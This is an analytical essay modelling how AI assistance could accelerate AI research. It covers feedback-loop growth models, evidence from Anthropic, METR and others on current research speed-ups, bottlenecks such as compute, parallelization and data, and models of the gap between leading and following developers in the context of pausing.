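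In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that plentiful AI work on some tasks can make up for slow growth in the tasks only people can do. The authors stress that without this assumption, adding more AI workers would help less and less, but they argue that growth could still be explosive if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. The 13% is therefore better read as a sign that several weak loops can add up than as a figure to watch for.

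Forethought considers the hardware loops stronger than the software loop. It gives about a 65% probability that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress, and about 80% that expanding chip production alone could. In their review of the macroeconomics of AI, Trammell and Korinek reach the related conclusion that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be.

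Hardware loops take longer because companies have to build factories and power supplies. A pause of a few weeks would end before most of the extra chips could arrive. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop also works inside a single company, since higher revenue lets it buy more chips. Withholding a finished model from customers therefore weakens the economic loop, while delaying its internal use weakens the software loop.

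### The delay between generations

In the Jones model, each gain in efficiency speeds up research at once. In reality a developer has to train, test and deploy a new model before the model can help build the next one. Burtsev therefore makes today's research depend on the capability that AI had some time ago:

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ(x(t − τ)).

Here x is capability, r is the baseline pace of research (unrelated to Eth and Davidson's r), and f(x) falls as ideas get harder to find. Φ is the help from AI, and τ is the delay before an improvement speeds up research.

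Burtsev's threshold resembles the three-term condition. It compares the gain from AI's help, after subtracting losses in testing and integration, with the rate at which research gets harder. The ratio of the two is a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and below 1 its effects die away.

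The delay doesn't change which side of the threshold a developer is on. It limits how fast an improvement can compound. If the reproduction number is R, then no matter how many chips and researchers the developer adds, the extra progress from an improvement can't grow faster than

ln R ÷ τ.

If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, as Burtsev assumes, the extra progress takes at least ten months to double. Halving the delay would halve that time.

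A waiting period adds directly to τ. Adding 14 days to a six-month cycle would lengthen the minimum doubling time by about 8%. If automation shortened the cycle to one month, the same 14 days would lengthen the minimum doubling time by almost half. A waiting period of fixed length may therefore slow a developer much more after automation than before, even if the feedback loop is no stronger. The minimum matters only when research is otherwise very fast, so the effect today is probably smaller.

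The delay also rules out infinite growth in the accelerating run, where the tenth doubling takes about eight days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. If that time has a lower limit above zero, a developer can complete only finitely many generations by a given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

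Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. When they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually capability approaches some ceiling. If this is right, each month of pausing would forgo more progress than the last only during the second phase. After that, each month would still forgo a lot of progress, but no more than the month before.

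### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models describe a single developer, or treat a whole industry or economy as if it were one. They can show how much progress a developer would forgo by halting, but not how far a rival would catch up. Ord mentions that faster progress would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, but his equations don't include the rival.

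The exception is an extension of Burtsev's model in which improvements also spread between laboratories. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If each also passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other, the number for the pair is 1.1, and progress accelerates in both. If one then stopped, the other would be left with 0.8, and its own improvements would begin to die away. A leader that paused would then slow its rival as well.

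Burtsev also simulates laboratories that share very little. The one with the strongest internal loop gradually moves further ahead of the others, much as the argument about pausing implies. As with the single-developer runs, Burtsev picked the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they can't show which of the two cases is closer to the AI industry of 2026.

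## Estimating how much AI now speeds up AI research

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already helps with research. Nobody can measure that directly, because doing so would require two copies of the same laboratory, one of them without AI. The indirect evidence ranges from counts of code, which show little about progress, to the rate at which one company's models have improved. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies.

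### Code written by AI

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures measure how much Claude is used, not how much time it saves. If people take as long to check Claude's code as they would have taken to write it, the share can approach 100% without any gain in speed.

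The amount of code is somewhat more informative. By Anthropic's own count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. That doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. If coding makes up a share c of the work and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

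1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ s).

With c at one half and s at 8, the factor is about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace.

The same reasoning makes the eightfold increase puzzling. If every research result required a fixed amount of code, and coding had been half the work, researchers could at most have doubled their code output. They must be writing code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort.

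Researchers dispute how much that extra code is worth. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Economists often assume that output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times as much code would then multiply research output by 2.8 if coding is half of the work, by 2 if it is a third and by 1.7 if it is a quarter. A reader who replied to Kwa described a less favourable case, in which a team tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

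### What researchers say about their own work

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, reported a productivity gain of about fourfold, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. Earlier system cards had relied on fewer than 20 people. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

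The estimate of 12 times for the newest internal model, from October, is double what staff reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence too, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend partly on whether people are asked about speed or value. With AI, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. If the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the researcher has worked much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. They reported a median speedup of 3 times, and three differently worded questions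 about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

When METR asked one of these questions about several dates, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about earlier errors of this kind, reported the smallest gains of any group.

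Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, research could have sped up by much less than 12 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, and the power rule used for code applies here too, quadrupling labour productivity multiplies total effort by 1.6, and a twelvefold increase multiplies it by 2.3. The very large numbers in the polls could therefore be roughly right even if the pace of progress has changed only modestly.

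### Trials and tests of AI on research work

Experiments can measure AI's effect without relying on people's own estimates. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (jasonmoon-dev, 2026) reports that the developers were about 20% slower with AI on code they already knew well. They overestimated AI's effect by around 40 percentage points, which implies they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

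The tools have improved so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. People's misjudgement of the tools is still relevant to every survey of this kind, although nobody knows whether people misjudge today's tools as badly.

METR (2026) later ran a second trial, but developers had come to expect more from AI, and the tasks on which they expected it to help most were often missing from the data. Some of the most active AI users were probably missing too. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It regards the result as a likely lower bound on AI's true effect. This selection problem will grow as AI tools improve, because participants must do some of their work without them.

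Another approach is to give the AI a research problem and judge the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic also compared its researchers' choices with Claude's. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

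Open-ended research is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the pattern in which AI helps more with carrying out research than with judging what is worth finding.

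In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, which limits how much time the system saves.

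Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all of its research with an R&D Automation Index. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

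The index tracks who leads the work, so it can't be read as a speed-up. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the formula for coding would give a factor of only 1.35. But the index leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, and METR heard that this help accounts for most of the acceleration.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure in public models.

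### How fast Anthropic's models have improved

The best evidence comes from the models themselves. If AI speeds up research, they should improve faster than they used to.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

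The public statement was therefore accurate about the central estimate but gave little idea of how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

METR's own assessment followed in November. METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes the company's internal benchmark results and unreleased models, and estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other sources of error as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

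METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

If the pace of progress has doubled, AI has sped up research by somewhat less than a factor of 2, because some of the doubling would have happened anyway. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then progress without AI's contribution would run at 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's range.

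| Present pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI's share of the increase | Implied research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If AI caused only half of the increase, the middle figure would be 1.3. But the calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, and including it would make the full speed-up somewhat larger. For Anthropic in October 2026, 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

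METR lists further reasons the estimate may be wrong in either direction. The index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how fast the models' real-world effects grew.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few models that outsiders cannot test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times.

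ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking fast, but it had also said publicly that the speedup was less than a factor of 2. METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration before it saw the data, according to thezvi, so wishful thinking on its part is less likely.

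### Why the public trend looks steady

Epoch AI's record of the best public models shows no speedup that large. The top ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. If the whole frontier had begun to move 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, the best score would have been nearly 12 points above that trend by September 2026, a gap that would be easy to see.

Both findings can be correct, because Epoch AI records the best public model from any company. Anthropic could speed up from below the average pace without changing how fast the best public models improve. The public data also lacked its newest models. When METR's analysis includes models from other laboratories, the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times, according to Lorica. This may mean that Anthropic has gained more from AI than its rivals, as the argument about pausing requires, or only that it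 was improving more slowly to begin with.

AI could be contributing to progress even if the slope stays steady. A steady pace requires extra research effort, and AI may have supplied part of it, with new staff and chips supplying the rest. In that case, progress would slow without AI, even though the curve did not visibly bend when researchers began using it.

### Whether the help is enough to sustain an acceleration

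A speed-up of 1.7 is possible even in a feedback loop that dies out. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three terms exceeds 1: the return to research, *a* (the response of research effort to capability), and *b* (the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency). Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures for the return to research and *b* to calculate how large *a* would need to be.

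They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They estimate b from Epoch AI's data on training compute, in which multiplying a model's compute by e (about 2.7) raises its ECI score by about 6.5 points. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Because they define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, they set b at 6.5.

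The condition becomes

1 × a × 6.5 > 1, or a > 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

To meet the condition, each extra ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. This is because a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency brings 6.5 points but also makes further gains harder to find. With a return to research of 1, the developer then needs 2.7 times as much effort to keep up its pace, and better AI has to supply that extra effort over those 6.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

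To see how close the industry is, Cunningham and colleagues go back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the Mythos Preview poll suggests, the gain per point was

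ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. That is well below the threshold, and the product of the three terms is 0.56.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have averaged ln 4 ÷ 8, or about 17% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

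Taken literally, the later polls also suggest a rise. The threefold increase from 4 times to 12 times would exceed the threshold if the newest internal model scored less than about 7 points above Mythos Preview.

But there are good reasons not to take them literally. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one input to research. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

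| Assumption | Extra research effort per ECI point | Threshold | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| Staff became only twice as productive | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |

The third row uses a higher estimate by Anson Ho, which covers the entire training process, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining. That estimate alone reverses the result. Research effort may also be growing faster now, which would lower the return to research again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less.

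That share can also be used to estimate a without asking staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer spends its research budget efficiently, a equals S × γ, where S is the fraction of the budget spent on running AI to do research and γ is the value of more capable AI relative to running more of it. In older data, γ was between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a developer would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI before the loop could sustain an acceleration. At 0.15, even the entire budget would be slightly too little.

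The evidence suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The labour-share correction seems hard to avoid, and it keeps the product below 1 even when combined with either of the two assumptions that would otherwise push it above 1. The weakest part of the calibration is the effect of one model generation on the next, because the polls compare working with AI to working without it.

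Developers could reduce this uncertainty without publishing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. No laboratory has released a figure for S.

They also suggest that companies run experiments in which teams receive random amounts of labour and computing power. Using AI labour would make these experiments cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.

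## Checking what could stop the feedback loop

The feedback loop could grow stronger for a while and then stall. As AI makes research labour plentiful, progress will depend more on whatever stays scarce, such as chips, time or good data. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that self-reinforcing growth usually slows long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when it would slow in AI research. What stays scarce also affects how much a developer loses by pausing, because rivals can copy some advantages far more easily than others.

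### Chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, because they do so by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays the same, the effect on research depends on how well labour can replace chips.

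Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a team with more labour might design its experiments better and need fewer of them. Inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits output no matter how much there is of the other, as when a kitchen hires more cooks but has only one oven. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

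A common formula for research effort E, with experimental compute K and labour L weighted equally, is

E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E = √(K × L). The table starts with K, L and E all at 1 and adds labour without adding chips.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |
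| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose the leader has 1,000 times the original labour, its rival has 10 times, and both have the same chips. If σ is 2, the leader's research effort is about 61 times the rival's. If σ is 0.5, it is only 10% greater. The leader would then gain far more from doubling its chips than from any improvement in its AI.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* by Tom Davidson discusses the case where σ is 0.83 and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A reader objected in the comments that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this fairly convincing and moved towards a higher σ, though he thought the objection was weaker against more realistic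 versions of the formula.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as we would expect if it can replace labour. From this shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

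But frontier models also grew, so a single experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

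We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% went to experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

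If σ is below 1, their model produces an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible, because people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Eth and Davidson reply in their Forethought report that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments already includes this effect. If efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models as capable as today's, but its next full run will also use twice as much effective compute, so the number of experiments it can run at that size stays the same. The reply therefore works only if researchers can learn what they need from models well below the frontier.

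In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider the intermediate case in which σ is 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the AI workforce without adding chips then raises effort by only 26%, a factor of 2^(1/3), and the return to research has to exceed 3 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. All of their central estimates of that return are below 3.

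Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers. They also want trials of whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. But few organisations have enough chips for a frontier training run, which is what testing a method at that scale requires.

### Gains that need larger training runs

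Some algorithms save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. In MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that such algorithms account for most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency. Most of the other innovations they tested saved only a small proportion of compute, which was about the same at every scale. Part of what looks like progress in software may therefore result from using more chips.

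Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until the developer can train with more compute.

AI researchers might also struggle to discover these algorithms on a small cluster. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

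However, developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer with a fixed number of chips would look for better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The historical pattern would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

If the pattern continues, a rival with fewer chips gains less from copying the leader's algorithms. A leader with the largest clusters could then pause with less fear of imitation, but a leader that was ahead mainly because of its methods could not.

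### Dividing the work among many researchers

Doing the same research twice is mostly worthless, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work and combine their results. The Jones model allows for some duplication, but it sets no upper limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

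In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires faster chips or some other technical advance. Researchers also have to choose different directions and learn from one another's results.

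Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion takes longer. If it can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

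AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read every experiment log. This could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

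A leader at this limit would gain nothing from more agents until it learned to coordinate them better. A rival with fewer agents could keep pace if it also had enough to reach the limit. But the leader would find it harder to make up for a pause, because running more experiments at once doesn't speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the last.

### Picking the easy gains first

The models so far measure progress with a single number, which doesn't show whether the remaining improvements are easy or hard for AI to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree.

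Let h be the share of possible improvements that agents can reach, x_P and x_A the spending on people and agents, and r_P and r_A the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still undiscovered is

h × e^(−r_P·x_P − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_P·x_P).

The first term covers improvements that agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose agents can find 40% of the improvements, and do so ten times as fast per dollar as people.

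| Spending | Share found by agents alone | Share found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $400,000 | 39% | 33% |
| $1 million | 40% | 63% |

The best plan is to use agents until their returns fall to the same level as people's returns, then switch to people. Each new model brings a jump in progress, after which progress slows to the pace people can sustain. In practice, frequent model releases and people's use of AI would smooth out the jumps.

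Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut training time by roughly 11%. He said the gains were real but the work was not yet groundbreaking research.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) is a more systematic test, based on a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. From two interviews with contributors and an AI model's ratings of past entries, METR estimated that a 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human labour. It then looked for the budget at which agents stop being better value than people, which was between $0 and $3,000 for the agents it tested.

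GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but their gains were small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR did not test newer models or people working with agents, and contributors' time is hard to value. The result supports the claim that returns fall quickly for a given model, but it gives little evidence of how much more the next model can achieve.

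Agents could still sustain an acceleration if each generation brought enough new improvements within reach of the next. Cunningham and Shetty state this condition using the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Each doubling of the horizon has to help produce more than one further doubling in the next generation.

In this model, the timing of a pause matters because a new AI system could find improvements fastest just after training. A developer that pauses then can still find those improvements later, but a rival with a similar system can find them in the meantime.

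### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge lists reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as one exception, but even that depends heavily on the problems. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that compared advances in model design since GPT-2 with advances in data. Data seemed to contribute more to progress between 2019 and 2024, although the article calls this reading naive.

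If AI can improve algorithms but can't produce better data, the loop will weaken. Filtering web text may give developers only a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic about data for later training, because AI could help design reinforcement learning environments, and developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

The effect on a leading developer depends on where the data comes from. If it comes from outside suppliers, rivals can buy similar data. If it comes from customers using the product, withholding a model from the public could slow the leader's research even while its staff keep using the model. If the leader generates the data with its own AI, its better models would still give it an advantage.

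### Progress on narrow tasks

The acceleration could also stay confined to work that is cheap to test. Checking whether a change makes a trained model run more efficiently is cheap, but finding out whether a new network design will work in a frontier model costs far more. Some of the work that is cheap to test also has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

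Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow progress could still spread if, for example, an agent trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

Until that happened, a leader's benchmark scores would overstate its lead, and it would lose less by pausing than you would expect from those scores. The exceptions are fields such as mathematics and software, where AI can also check its results.

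### Pausing when chips set the pace

Under the compounding argument, a developer that falls behind in capability also improves more slowly afterwards. If chips determine the speed of progress, a developer that keeps its chips can resume at its old speed. If the leader has 1.5 times as many chips as its rival and progress is proportional to chips, a complete halt for a month loses the leader progress that would take the rival 1.5 months, both before and after automation. This loss grows only if the leader's share of the chips grows.

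A partial pause would set a developer back even less. If OpenAI had postponed its final training runs in 2024 and moved their 10% share of its computing power to experiments, the computing power for experiments would have grown by about 11%. With compute accounting for two-thirds of research effort, effort would have risen by about 7%. The gain might be smaller today, and some experiments might have depended on the postponed models, but research would have continued.

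A developer that also stops its experiments permanently loses that computing time. The company with the best models may not have the most chips. If a rival has more, the leader was probably going to lose its lead anyway, and a pause would make that happen sooner.

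## Modelling the gap between leader and follower

If a leader and a follower progress at the same rate and automation speeds up their research equally, the ratio of the leader's capabilities to the follower's stays the same. That ratio grows only if being ahead also makes a developer progress faster.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. Suppose a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and one country starts out twice as large as another, with initial growth of 10% a year compared with the other's 5%. The larger country will be three times the size of the smaller one after five years and 11 times its size after nine.

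One objection to this argument, which Forethought finds fairly convincing, is that followers can copy what the leader discovers. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

The Jones model gives an idea of how much copying it takes to stop a lead from growing. In that model, the growth rate g is proportional to A^p, where A is algorithmic efficiency. If β is 1, p is the product of the three terms minus 1, so it is positive when acceleration is self-sustaining. For two developers with the same staff and chips and a small gap between them, the leader grows faster by about p × g × D, where D is the log gap. If copying closes the gap at a rate of d a year, then

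dD/dt = (p × g − d) × D.

When efficiency doubles every six months, g is about 1.4 a year. With a product of 1.5, p × g is 0.7. Both developers then accelerate without limit, but the gap between them shrinks if d is more than 0.7.

If the product is below 1, p is negative, and the gap shrinks even without copying because the leader is working on harder problems. Cunningham and colleagues think the product is below 1 today, although it is rising.

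### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economic bloc. By a decisive economic advantage he means a lead that feeds on itself until no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. His equation for the technology gap is

dD/dt = φ + λ × D + β × Z.

The first term, φ, is a temporary outside advantage, such as better research organisations. Z is the log gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy, and β is how much the leader learns from using AI more. λ and β here are unrelated to the exponents in the Jones model. D is broader here than a gap in algorithmic efficiency, since it covers everything that makes a unit of human or AI labour more productive.

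The important term is λ, which combines the leader's self-reinforcing progress with the follower's catch-up and plays the same role as p × g − d above. When λ is positive, the existing gap causes further widening, and when λ is negative, diffusion (the spread of technology from leader to follower) closes the gap. At −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it.

If the leader has a permanent outside advantage, such as more chips, a negative λ doesn't bring the two sides level. Instead, the gap settles where the two forces balance, at φ divided by the size of λ. With φ at 0.5 a year and λ at −0.14, it settles at about 3.6, which is a 35-fold advantage. Automation could therefore increase a lead by raising φ, which raises the level at which the gap settles, or by making λ positive, so that the gap never settles.

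### Where the upper bound on λ comes from

Sytsma lets λ range from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The lower end comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value. The upper end has no historical precedent, so he constructs it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress.

Software that doubles in efficiency every six months improves at ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 a year. If automation makes progress four times as fast, it adds three times that rate. Sytsma assumes that only half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that only a quarter of the speed-up persists as a gap after the follower has imitated the rest. This gives

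λ = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.5.

The bound depends heavily on these choices. If half of the speed-up persisted instead of a quarter, the bound would be about 1.05. If the speed-up were 1.7, the central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, the bound would be 0.12. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, which is the most extreme form of the third premise of the argument about pausing.

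A more basic problem is that the formula calculates how fast the gap widens, in log points a year, but Sytsma uses the result as λ, which the equation then multiplies by the size of the gap, D. The slip is easy to miss because log points have no units. The two readings agree only when D is 1, a 2.7-fold advantage.

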